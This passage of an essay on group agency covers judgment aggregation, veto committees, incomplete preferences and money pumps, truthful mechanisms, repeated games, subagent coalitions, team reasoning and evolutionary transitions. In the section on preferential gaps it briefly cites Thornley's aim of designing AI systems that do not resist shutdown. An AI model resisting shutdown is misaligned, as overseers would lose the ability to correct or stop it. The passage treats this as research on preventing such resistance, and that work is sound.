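The remedy can produce a decision that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore has majority support, so the company gives up the pay rise, although all three workers would vote against that. Weak Pareto rules out the corresponding result for preferences, so the workers may reasonably decide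 not to accept such a result for the sake of consistency.

The group must also agree on what counts as a premise. A worker who is sure that the company shouldn't give up the pay rise could start from that and infer that one of the three premises is false. In groups that make decisions over time, the order of the decisions may settle by accident which ones serve as premises. If a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, it may be committed by September to cutting other spending, even if most members oppose that.

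### Whether the group's views reduce to its members' views

If the court votes on the premises, the judges' views on liability don't determine its ruling. Suppose judges 1 and 2 both find that the contract was valid but wasn't breached, while judge 3 again answers yes to everything. The same two judges as before think the defendant isn't liable, but the court's ruling changes to "not liable" because a majority now rejects "breach".

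In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on one question depends on its members' judgments on the whole set of questions, not on that question alone. They see this as compatible with individualism, since only the members' contributions determine what the group thinks. It also means we can't find out what a group believes about a question by polling its members on that question.

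They go further in their book *Group Agency*, arguing that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) rejects this argument as invalid. The court example supports the objection, because anyone who knows the voting rule and how each judge voted on the two premises can work out the ruling. A reduction fails if it leaves out the rule or looks at only one question, so a factorisation of the court has to include the judges' views on all the connected questions and the rule that combines them.

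### Committees that need everyone's consent

The directors lost money because each trade needed only two votes. Each trade took the outvoted director from their first choice to their third. If every director could have vetoed a trade, the firm would have refused all three.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that a committee with vetoes is a good model of agents that don't maximise utility but can't be exploited either. Suppose two people share a pizza. One cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms:

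| | Pepperoni fan | Mushroom fan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The two members accept a swap only if neither loses and at least one gains. If they have pepperoni or mushroom, they refuse to swap it for the other. If they start with a plain pizza, they take whichever topping they are offered first and keep it until someone offers both.

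This differs from being indifferent between the toppings. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if we add a dollar to it, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and the committee has one too. Suppose it has mushroom, and someone offers pepperoni with olives, which are worth an extra 0.1 to each member. The mushroom fan still refuses, because their utility would fall from 1 to 0.1.

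An agent with such a gap has *incomplete* preferences. For some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. It therefore can't be an expected-utility maximiser, which can compare any two options.

Still, no series of trades can leave the committee with something it ranks below its starting point, because no trade lowers either member's utility. Every trade also raises their total utility, so the committee can't return to a pizza it has given up and be charged repeatedly for the same cycle of trades.

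Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences have no cycles. Each member ranks the options, and the committee prefers one option to another only if its members agree. The smallest number of members that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. As with other divisions of an agent, the members aren't unique. We could replace the two fans with one person who ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and another who ranks them as plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both. This committee would accept and refuse the same swaps, so we can't infer its members from its choices.

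His main real-world example is a financial market. Traders make only exchanges they expect to benefit from, so a market resembles a committee whose members have vetoes. Yet he says that a market has no utility function in general, because its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. Two markets with the same prices can hold different assets if different traders became rich in each. A market also can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another, since the traders who would lose from a change never agree to it.

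### Trading away vetoes

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong about such committees, because vetoes can make members miss gains that they could all share. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as the example, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

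John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both might gain if they agreed to give up their vetoes.

Suppose that half the time they will start with mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, and the other half they will start with anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they refuse both swaps. David expects

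0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2,

and John expects 1.5. If they give up both vetoes before they know which pizza they will start with, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, with equal probability. David then expects 2.5 and John expects 2, so both gain 0.5.

The exchange may be unfair if one swap comes up more often. Suppose they start with mushroom only 20% of the time and with anchovy 80% of the time. Giving up both vetoes would then lower David's expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto for certain, and a lottery cancels David's with a probability of 1/4. The results are as follows:

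| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Randomised contract | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, while pepperoni replaces mushroom. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain.

The same trick works whenever a group prefers B (here pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but has a gap between C (anchovy) and each of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. A group without such a trio can treat its gaps as ties and give every option a number, so it already acts like a utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have a reason to keep making contracts until no such trio remains.

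The argument depends on several premises:

- The members can make binding contracts, and bargaining over them doesn't break down.
- They sign before they know which offers they will get, and they agree on how likely each offer is.
- The relevant swaps have some chance of coming up. One commenter objected that death is irreversible, so nobody can offer to reverse it, and a contract that relies on such a swap is worthless.
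- Once trading starts, the members judge each offer by itself, without considering what it might lead to.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the last premise fits badly with the others, because members who ignore the future while trading would have to think ahead when they sign. They suggest this could happen if evolution or a designer chooses the preferences beforehand. Otherwise, they would replace the members' utilities with values that account for later trades, but they haven't fully worked out this version.

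*Why Not Subagents?* also challenges economists who think that markets don't act like a single utility maximiser. It argues that if they were right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. One commenter doubted that economists have established the claim, because he or she had helped search the economics literature and found no proof that markets in general lack a utility function. Another thought that contracts may cost too much to make, and that private information may stop members from agreeing on them.

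### Keeping gaps without losing anything

Thornley wants artificial agents to have preferential gaps because he hopes to use the gaps to design systems that don't resist being shut down. This would be harder if capable agents tended to remove their gaps.

The usual argument against gaps is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−. Thornley points out that its preferences never require this, because it can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to choose something it likes less, provided it knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z).

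David and John have the opposite problem, since they miss a gain by refusing to trade. Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell with the *Caprice Rule*. Under this rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. They can't keep the mushroom under the rule, because pepperoni is better for both. The rule doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, so their preferences stay incomplete.

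Thornley argues that this leaves Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. If an agent foresees its trades, it can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, it won't know it has lost anything, so it has no reason to change.

Wentworth answered that agents can think ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that they can then treat each choice as a lottery. Suppose that if the pair take the anchovy, they have a 50% chance of being able to swap it for pepperoni, and that they would make the swap. Taking the anchovy is worth 2.5 to David, up from 1, and

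0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

to John, the same as mushroom. The Caprice Rule tells them to take it. If the chance is only 25%, the anchovy is worth 1.5 to John, and the rule allows either choice.

Another commenter thought that refusing would still be a mistake in the second case, because the pair would end up with either pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, or anchovy, which they don't rank below mushroom. Thornley disagreed, because an option can be worse in a way that matters even if the agent doesn't rank it lower overall. For example, anchovy is worth half as much as mushroom to John. Thornley also showed that an agent that always preferred such gambles would have cyclic preferences.

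In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studies a similar rule. At each point, the agent looks at the plans it finds acceptable and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The rule only decides between options the agent likes equally or cannot rank, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

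The agent might still gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He proves that agents that don't foresee all their future choices always keep some gaps in their preferences, however many choices they make. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule only moves the problem to the start, since the agent settles its later choices as soon as it picks a plan. The plan does settle the agent's later behaviour, but the gap still affects which plans it could have picked, and a small bonus for one plan need not change its choice, as it would if the agent were indifferent.

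Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent loses something by having gaps in its preferences if it judges each offer by itself. But Thornley and Petersen show that an agent that can choose between whole plans can avoid the loss and keep its gaps. In the case with 20% and 80%, such an agent can adopt the randomised contract as its plan and never have to make a swap that it ranks as worse.

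A committee, like Garrabrant's couple, can follow such a plan only if its members keep to it. Suppose David and John have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. The group has no preference between the two, but David wants to keep the anchovy. If he can still veto the trade, John has good reason to block the earlier swap from mushroom to anchovy.

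## Agreements that self-interested members will keep

David and John's plan could fail in two ways. While they negotiate, either can lie about how much he likes each pizza to get better terms. When the offers come in, whoever is doing badly under the deal has a reason to break it. An agreement to maximise the sum or the product of members' utilities has the same problems, because the group can follow it only if members report their utilities honestly and then accept the result.

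### Rules that reward honesty

A group can only learn its members' utilities by asking, so choosing the option with the highest sum rewards members who exaggerate. If an export drive is worth 6 to sales and longer production runs are worth 5 to the workshop, the workshop can get the longer runs by claiming they are worth 7. Richard Ngo concludes that members who can't guarantee each other's honesty will want an incentive-compatible rule, under which each does best by reporting truthfully.

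His simplest example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes whichever piece he prefers. Bob has no reason to take the piece he likes less. Alice can guarantee herself half of the cake's value to her by cutting it into two pieces she likes equally.

Alice can still exploit this rule if she knows what Bob likes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice likes both equally but Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets 74.5% of the cake. The rule still protects Bob, who gets just over half the chocolate, but Alice gets more than she would from an even cut. If she is wrong about Bob and he likes both flavours, he takes the larger piece and leaves her 25.5%. An even cut is therefore the safe choice for someone who knows little about the other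 person.

Voting rules have a similar weakness. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from the members' rankings. If at least three options can win and members may have any ranking, then either one member dictates the winner or a member can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

For example, among the furniture maker's three directors, Dora favours the showroom, Ed the saw and Fay the van. If each votes for their favourite and Dora breaks the tie, the firm gets the showroom, which is Ed's last choice. Ed does better by voting for the van, his second choice, which then wins by two votes to one.

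A group can escape the theorem, but each way out has a cost:

- With only two options, majority voting is truthful, but someone has to decide which two options the group will consider.
- If the options can be arranged in a line as Duncan Black described, choosing the median favourite is truthful. Many disagreements don't have this shape.
- Under random dictator, a member's vote matters only if the lottery picks that member, so lying never helps. But the lottery can pick one member's favourite when everyone would have preferred a compromise to the lottery.
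- The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments, and the money has to leave the group.

### The cost of honest trade

The last of these costs would disappear if members could simply pay each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this generally fails even for one buyer, one seller and one object. They assume that each side knows only its own value for the object, and that the two ranges of possible values overlap. No rule can then meet all four of these conditions:

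- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside puts in money.

Suppose the workshop owns a cabinet that sales wants for the showroom. Each department's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. In fact, it is worth £40 to the workshop and £60 to sales. A broker could get honest reports by using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which bases each department's price only on the other's report. The broker would then charge sales £40 and pay the workshop £60, losing £20, which is the entire gain from the trade. Averaged over all the values the departments might have, the loss is £16.67, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula shows that no efficient rule has a smaller average subsidy.

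Without a subsidy, the departments do best if they trade only when sales values the cabinet at least £25 more than the workshop does. To do this, each department names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if sales offers at least as much as the workshop asks. In equilibrium, the workshop asks for two thirds of its value plus £25, and sales offers two thirds of its value plus £8.33. Here the workshop asks for £51.67 and sales offers £48.33, so they miss a trade that would have gained them £20. The departments miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, but they lose only about 16% of the possible benefit because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

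More haggling wouldn't help. For any bargaining procedure, we can imagine a coordinator who asks both sides for their values and then does whatever they would have done in that procedure. If either side could gain by lying to the coordinator, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. A proof that covers all honest reporting rules therefore covers all bargaining procedures. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) uses the same approach to study when two sides negotiating over several assets at once can reach efficient deals.

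The theorem depends on values that can fall anywhere in a range. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. The losses can also become very small in markets with many buyers and sellers, where no single trader has much influence on the price, but this doesn't help a mind or a firm with only a few powerful parts.

### How patience sustains cooperation

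Honest reports don't stop a member from breaking the agreement later. For example, sales and the workshop may agree to share their plans every week. Each week, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as before. Each scores 3 if both share and 2 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it scores 4 and the other scores 1.

If the departments expect to keep working together, each can threaten to stop sharing for good once the other withholds. Let d be the value today of a point that a department will score next week. If both always share, each expects

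3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A department that withholds now gets 4 this week and 2 in every later week:

4 + 2d + 2d² + … = 4 + 2d/(1 − d).

Sharing is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4 × (1 − d) + 2d,

which means that d must be at least 1/2. If d is 0.8, sharing is worth 15 and withholding is worth 12, so the agreement holds. If d is 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and withholding is worth 5.33, so it fails.

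The number d also reflects the chance that there will be a next week. If a department values next week's points at 0.9, but there is an even chance that the firm will close before then, d is only 0.45. The size of the temptation matters too. If withholding from a partner who shares scored 10 instead of 4, d would have to be at least

(10 − 3)/(10 − 2) = 0.875.

This is why repetition does little to protect an agreement that stakes almost everything on one coin toss. The loser gives up a lot at once and may have little left to gain from future cooperation.

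The threat is credible in one sense, because once both departments withhold, neither gains by sharing alone. But both would gain by forgiving each other and starting again, and if they expect to do that, the threat is weaker. Cooperation can also collapse if a department mistakes a late email for a broken promise, or if both know which week will be their last. Neither has a reason to share in that last week. Since they will withhold then whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to share the week before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first week. Even very patient departments might never start cooperating, since withholding every week is also an equilibrium.

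### Contracts, side payments and the cost of bargaining

With a binding contract, members don't need to be patient. If the director fines a department 2 points whenever it withholds, withholding scores 2 instead of 4 when the other shares, and 0 instead of 2 when the other withholds. Sharing is then better in both cases, even in a single week. But the director must be able to detect withholding and be willing to impose the fine.

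Members can also pay each other to give something up. Suppose the workshop's saw drives customers out of the showroom. Running it in the afternoon is worth £300 a week to the workshop and costs sales £500 a week. If the workshop has the right to run the saw, sales can pay it £400 to stop, and each is £100 better off. If sales has the right to quiet, the workshop can't offer sales enough to give it up. The saw stops in both cases, and who holds the right affects only whether sales has to pay.

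The economist Ronald Coase drew attention to this pattern in 1960 and noted that it requires bargaining to cost little. If lawyers and meetings cost more than the £200 the departments could gain from a deal, the departments won't make one, and a workshop with the right to run the saw will keep running it. Bargaining can also be difficult when many people must agree, since each can hold out for most of the gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that private information can block deals even when bargaining costs nothing.

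Subagents inside one mind have no director or court to enforce their contracts, a problem Ngo raised in an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*. An agent may be under great pressure to break a commitment its younger self made, especially if the younger self was badly mistaken. The younger self may also have been unable to predict whether its later self would keep it.

Ngo suggests that an agent could reason from symmetry. If it ignores its past self's commitments, it has little reason to expect its future self to honour the commitments it makes now. Keeping commitments might then become a focal point on which successive selves converge. This resembles the reasoning in the departments' repeated game, except that a past self can't punish anyone. It works only if the future self sees its choice as the same kind of choice the present self faces, and a clever future self could always find some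 difference. Ngo proposes looking for such a focal point but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

### Ngo's design for a coalition

In March 2025, Ngo described in more detail what a coalition of subagents might look like. He reached the design by two routes. In the first, he started with several expected-utility maximisers and considered how they would agree to act together. In the second, he started with a single active-inference agent and changed it so that its parts couldn't gain by misleading each other.

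On the first route, members bargain over how the group will make decisions instead of over what it will decide. In practice they can't foresee every situation, so they can't agree on a complete plan. Agreeing to maximise a weighted sum doesn't need such foresight, but any member could lose out if the weights later turn out badly for it. A decision rule gives members some control in situations that nobody considered. For example, each member could take charge of one kind of decision, or one member could choose who decides. Ngo thinks standard bargaining solutions, such as Nash's, should apply in principle to a choice between rules, but he knows of little work on this.

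On the second route, he replaces the averages in active inference with a different mechanism for each part of decision-making.

#### Markets for beliefs

A part of an agent can shift a confidence-weighted average by exaggerating, as the dispute over the room's temperature showed. Ngo would have the parts trade in a *prediction market* instead. A share in "the oak arrives on Friday" pays £1 if that happens. If the price is 60p and a part thinks the chance is 80%, it expects to gain 20p on each share it buys. If it pushes the price above 80p, it expects to lose money on each share it buys above that price. Inside an agent, the money would represent influence.

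A market also lets parts specialise in what they know best, and it rewards them for removing contradictions between prices. If shares in "Friday" cost 60p and shares in "not Friday" cost 50p, a part can sell one of each for £1.10 and pay out only £1. But a part that cares about more than its trading profits may have a reason to mislead. If the firm will build a showroom only when shares in the showroom's success trade at a high enough price, a part that badly wants the showroom may accept a loss to push the price up.

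#### Auctions for plans

Ngo doesn't use the same market to choose actions, because a part can profit by predicting any one piece of a plan it expects to happen, but it needs control over every piece at once to carry a plan out. For example, the sales department can't hold a trade fair if it controls the stand but not the date.

The agent therefore has to give control to one plan, and if it chooses the plan with the highest claimed value, every part has a reason to overstate the value of its own plan. Ngo suggests an auction, based on a framework that Abram Demski and others developed. Parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns. If a plan earns 50 on average, a part that bids 80 wins control but loses an average of 30. Ngo calls this solution a hunch. He also says he is confused about how active inference chooses actions, so he only suspects that it has the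 problem the auction is meant to fix.

#### Votes for values

Ngo proposes that the parts vote on values, because a market can't settle bets about them. A bet about Friday's delivery can be settled on Friday, but no event ever shows whether a firm should have cared more about exports or about its staff. Ngo follows Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who modelled moral decisions as a parliament that uses *random-ballot voting*. Under this method, which amounts to the random dictator rule, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

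The rule involves chance, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it. The rule also encourages compromise. Suppose two parts have equal votes, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 7. Each expects 5 if they vote for their favourites, but gets 7 if both switch to the compromise. Ngo expects many such deals to build coalitions out of smaller coalitions.

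The same bargaining makes the rule vulnerable to threats, as he admits. Suppose the first part says it will vote for an option that is worth 9 to itself and −10 to the second part. Without a deal, the first part now expects 4.5 and the second expects 0. The second part would therefore accept a deal that is worth 9 to the first part and only 3 to itself, which it would have refused when it expected 5. So parts have a reason to start with extreme positions, because others will then offer concessions to get them to compromise.

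In the simulation of five countries, the random dictator rule left each country without a lasting goal. Ngo's design might avoid this because it doesn't have to draw a winner. The agent can treat the vote shares as a probability distribution over outcomes and judge a plan by how far its results would diverge from that distribution. The goal then stays the same as long as the votes don't change.

#### Whether the two routes meet

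A group that follows a decision rule doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained well over decision rules would often end up with something like his market, auctions and votes. We could then treat the market's prices as the group's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goal.

His main evidence is Critch's theorem, under which members with different forecasts gain or lose influence as those forecasts prove right or wrong. This looks like a prediction market, and it follows from what the members want before they know what will happen. But Critch assumed that the members' beliefs were known, so his theorem doesn't show that members who could lie would choose a market. It also doesn't support the auctions or the voting.

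A commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that two merging agents would always want a Pareto-optimal deal, and that an expected-utility maximiser with suitable weights can deliver any such deal, if necessary after some coin tosses. Replying to another commenter with a similar objection, Ngo agreed about the ideal case but said that the approach fails when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Members may lie while negotiating, or desert once they see that they will get nothing more. Ngo and the commenters differ mainly on whether these are practical details or signs of a deeper fault in expected utility.

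*Coalitional agency* lists further difficulties. Bargaining requires subagents that understand their situation, which is plausible for something as large as a person's worldview but much less so for smaller parts. If every subagent has a say in every decision, the group may become slow and tangled, as ageing organisations do. Giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility would help, but someone has to redraw the areas from time to time, and subagents may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. Ngo describes his work on the design as vague and tentative. Nobody has yet proved that the three mechanisms remain truthful when one agent uses them together.

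### Giving control to the part with most to lose

Mark Humphrys built a simpler system that does run. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) describes how its parts compete for control, and his sketch of a larger society of mind relies on the same competition. Each part has learned how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and the part that would lose the most reward if its preferred action weren't taken gets control. The parts don't negotiate or understand each other.

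A part's W-value measures this loss. Suppose the agent is in situation x, and part i wants action aᵢ but another part wins. Part i then observes the reward rᵢ that it receives and the new situation y, and adjusts its W-value according to the rule

Wᵢ(x) → Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(y, b)).

The arrow means that the value on the left moves partway towards the value on the right. Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) is the total reward the part expected from its own action. The bracket is what it actually got, and max Qᵢ(y, b) is the value to the part of the best action b in the new situation. The number γ, which Humphrys sets at 0.6, makes later rewards count for less.

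For example, suppose a part expected 10 from its own action. The winner's action gives it a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 5 to it. Its loss is

10 − (1 + 0.6 × 5) = 6.

If its W-value starts at 0 and moves halfway to 6 each time, it becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, until it passes the winner's or settles near 6. The winner's W-value stays fixed. If it followed the same rule, it would fall towards zero, since a part that gets its way loses nothing, and control would pass back and forth forever.

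Letting the part with the most to lose choose the action may work better than letting the part with the highest expected reward choose. Suppose action A is worth 1.1 to the first part and 0 to the second, while action B is worth 1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. If the part with the highest expected reward chooses, it picks A, for a total of 1.1. But the first part would lose only 0.1 by giving way, while the second would lose 0.9. Under Humphrys's rule, the second part therefore chooses, and the total is 1.9.

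He tested several methods on a simulated house robot that has to clean up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge. These are the best scores he found:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for everything | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with fixed priorities | 8.6 |
| W-values, with each part seeing only what it needs | 13.4 |
| Central controller that learns which part to obey | 13.6 |
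| W-values, with each part seeing everything | 14.9 |
| Highest expected reward wins | 15.3 |
| Parts compare losses directly before acting | 18.2 |

In the last method, the parts share a set of actions, so each can work out its loss immediately instead of learning it from experience. Control passes to whichever part would lose most under the current leader's action, if that loss exceeds the one that put the leader in charge. With eight parts, settling on a leader took 2.3 rounds on average.

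Humphrys concludes that selfish parts spot opportunities better than a central controller does. The evidence for using losses is weaker, because obeying the part with the highest expected reward beat two of the three methods based on losses. He attributes this to the robot's world, which contains few conflicts like the one in the two-action example. He did not test choosing the action with the highest total reward across all the parts. The selfish parts also had some central guidance, because Humphrys used the robot's overall score to search for the best size of reward for each part, although the parts themselves never had access to that score.

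The sizes of the rewards matter because a part whose rewards are ten times larger also has losses ten times larger, so it wins more often. Humphrys's parts can't change their own rewards, so they can't exploit this. Strategic parts would claim enormous losses, because they pay nothing for winning. Ngo's auction prevents this by making the winner pay, but the parts must be able to work out what a plan is worth.

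The method can also choose badly even when no part lies. Humphrys notes in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that one part with a loss of 0.5 outweighs three parts with losses of 0.3 each. He compares the process to a town meeting where everyone agrees except one person. If that person gets their way, someone else may be even more annoyed, and the chain of complaints can end in a poor decision. When the parts share the same actions, he recommends choosing the action with the smallest maximum loss. For the two parts that value a compromise at 7, that action is the compromise, and each part has a loss of 3. Under the original contest, one of them wins and the other has a loss of 10.

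This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how well its worst-off member does. But Humphrys compares how much each part loses instead of how well it does, because otherwise a part that scored badly whatever happened would control the agent even though it could gain nothing by doing so.

### Members who share a purpose

The members described so far have kept to an agreement because doing so was in their interest. Some groups seem to work differently. Two people carrying a piano upstairs, for example, don't usually calculate whether to let go. Philosophers and economists have tried to explain such cases by proposing that the members ask themselves a different question.

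#### What should we do?

The clearest example is the game of *Hi-Lo*, which is the two colleagues' earlier choice between plans A and B with the plans renamed. Each player gets 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low" and nothing if they differ. It seems obvious that both should choose high.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, explain why that conclusion doesn't follow from standard game theory. A rational player should make the same choice as the other player, whether high or low. To predict the other's choice, each has to predict what the other expects, and this reasoning never determines a choice, because both choosing low is also an equilibrium. Yet in an experiment they cite, 54 of 56 students chose high, both when it paid ten times as much as low and when it paid only a ninth more.

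*Team reasoning* replaces the question "what should I do?" with "what should we do?" The economist Michael Bacharach was among those who developed the idea, and Gold and Sugden write it out as an argument with explicit premises:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, meaning that they think of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Every member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
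4. One combination of actions achieves it best.

The conclusion is that I should do my part of that combination. The last three premises must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose high, so each chooses high without having to predict the other's choice.

The same argument can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden report that typically 40% to 50% of people cooperate in experiments where they play once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach argues that this happens because some players see the game as a problem for "us" and others see it as a problem for "me". In his account, those who think as a team also have some idea of how likely the other player is to do so.

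We can work out how this affects their choice. Suppose the group's objective is worth 6 if both departments share their plans, 4 if neither does, and only 3 if one does, because the group dislikes unequal results. Each department thinks as a team with probability w, and otherwise withholds. If departments that think as a team share, the expected value is

6w² + 3 × 2w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 4 − 2w + 4w².

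This is higher than 4 only if w is above 1/2. If the objective were the sum of the two scores, its value would be 5 when only one department shares. Sharing would then be best for the team no matter how unlikely the other department was to share. A team reasoner might therefore keep sharing with a partner who almost always takes advantage.

Robert Sugden's version gives members more protection. A member is ready to do their part, but acts only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Long experience of cooperation can give members that reason, so repeated play may support team reasoning as well as replace it.

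#### Shared intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts with intentions instead of a method of reasoning. Suppose two people intend to go to Edinburgh together. Each intends that they make the trip, partly because of the other's intention, and both know this. Their smaller plans must also fit together, as when one checks the timetable and the other buys the tickets. The group's intention consists of these connected intentions and beliefs, so it requires no separate group mind.

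Gold and Sugden object that Bratman's basic conditions also seem to fit some rivals. Suppose two people want the same resource. Each gets 2 if they share it and loses 5 if they fight. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. When everyone expects the first person to demand and the second to back down, each person's intention fits the other's and depends on it. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, but they are hardly acting together.

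Bratman adds conditions that would exclude this case. Partners must respond to each other as they act, as two singers do in a duet, and must be willing in at least some circumstances to help if a new problem comes up. Gold and Sugden reply that these conditions rely on an understanding of cooperation that the theory was supposed to provide. In their view, the rivals lack a shared intention because each reasoned about what "I" should do. The same behaviour can therefore be collective in one pair and not in another, and an observer who relies only on prediction may be unable to tell the difference.

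Blomberg mentions a different worry in *Intentional cooperation*, that interlocking intentions may demand too much conceptual sophistication from the participants. This matters for any theory that has to cover simple subagents as well as people. Team reasoning is no easier, since participants need the concept of "we" and must know a good deal about what others know.

#### Where the common purpose comes from

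Neither theory fully explains how a common purpose arises. Team reasoning starts from the premises that members identify with the group and want to achieve its objective, and Gold and Sugden acknowledge that it presupposes group agency. Bratman shows how a shared intention could consist of individual ones, but he doesn't explain how people come to make the commitment. Gold and Sugden see the two accounts as complementary. Bratman describes the commitment to act together, and team reasoning describes how committed members choose their actions.

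Several theorists have tried to fill the gap. Bacharach thought that people are more likely to think as "we" when individual reasoning could lead to a result worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Experiments could test this explanation, but it covers when people identify with a group, not what the group's objective will be. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a group by expressing commitments to each other, which oblige them to do their part. Others have argued that morality requires people to reason as a team.

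It is harder to show that a self-interested member could simply decide to join. Petersson (2016) discusses an assumption he finds in the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's work, that people can rationally choose to switch between individual and collective perspectives. If the sales department judges the switch by its own score, it does best when only the workshop thinks as a team, because sales then gets 4 instead of 3. Switching would raise sales' score only if the workshop could see that sales had switched and would share its plans for that reason. If sales judges the switch by the firm's objective instead, it has already adopted the collective perspective.

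Gold and Sugden accept a similar limit. Reasoning about how to achieve a goal can begin only after someone has settled whose goal it is. A joiner who feels loyal to both the workshop and the firm can work out how best to serve each, but he can't use that reasoning to choose between them.

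## How organisms were built from competing parts

Living things are the best-documented superagents whose parts could have competed, and biologists can test what keeps those parts together. Unlike a joiner deciding whether to serve the workshop or the firm, a liver cell can't consider whom to serve. It still works for a body that will pass on its genes only through other cells, the eggs or sperm.

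Here, a "goal" is whatever natural selection favours. Genes that are good at spreading become common, so we can predict much of what an animal or cell does by treating it as if it wanted to leave as many copies of its genes as possible. Two parts of a group are in conflict when each part's genes would spread best under a different outcome.

### From separate lives to one

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of *major evolutionary transitions*, including the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the origin of animals and plants from single cells, and the origin of colonies. After such a transition, units that could once reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted new ways of passing on information, such as language. According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in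 Land Plants*, a leading approach today excludes these and includes only the events that created a new kind of individual.

Biologists have proposed several conditions that help such a whole to form and last:

- *Shared descent*: the parts are relatives, so they have many genes in common.
- *A single-cell stage*: each generation starts again from one cell, which makes the parts almost identical.
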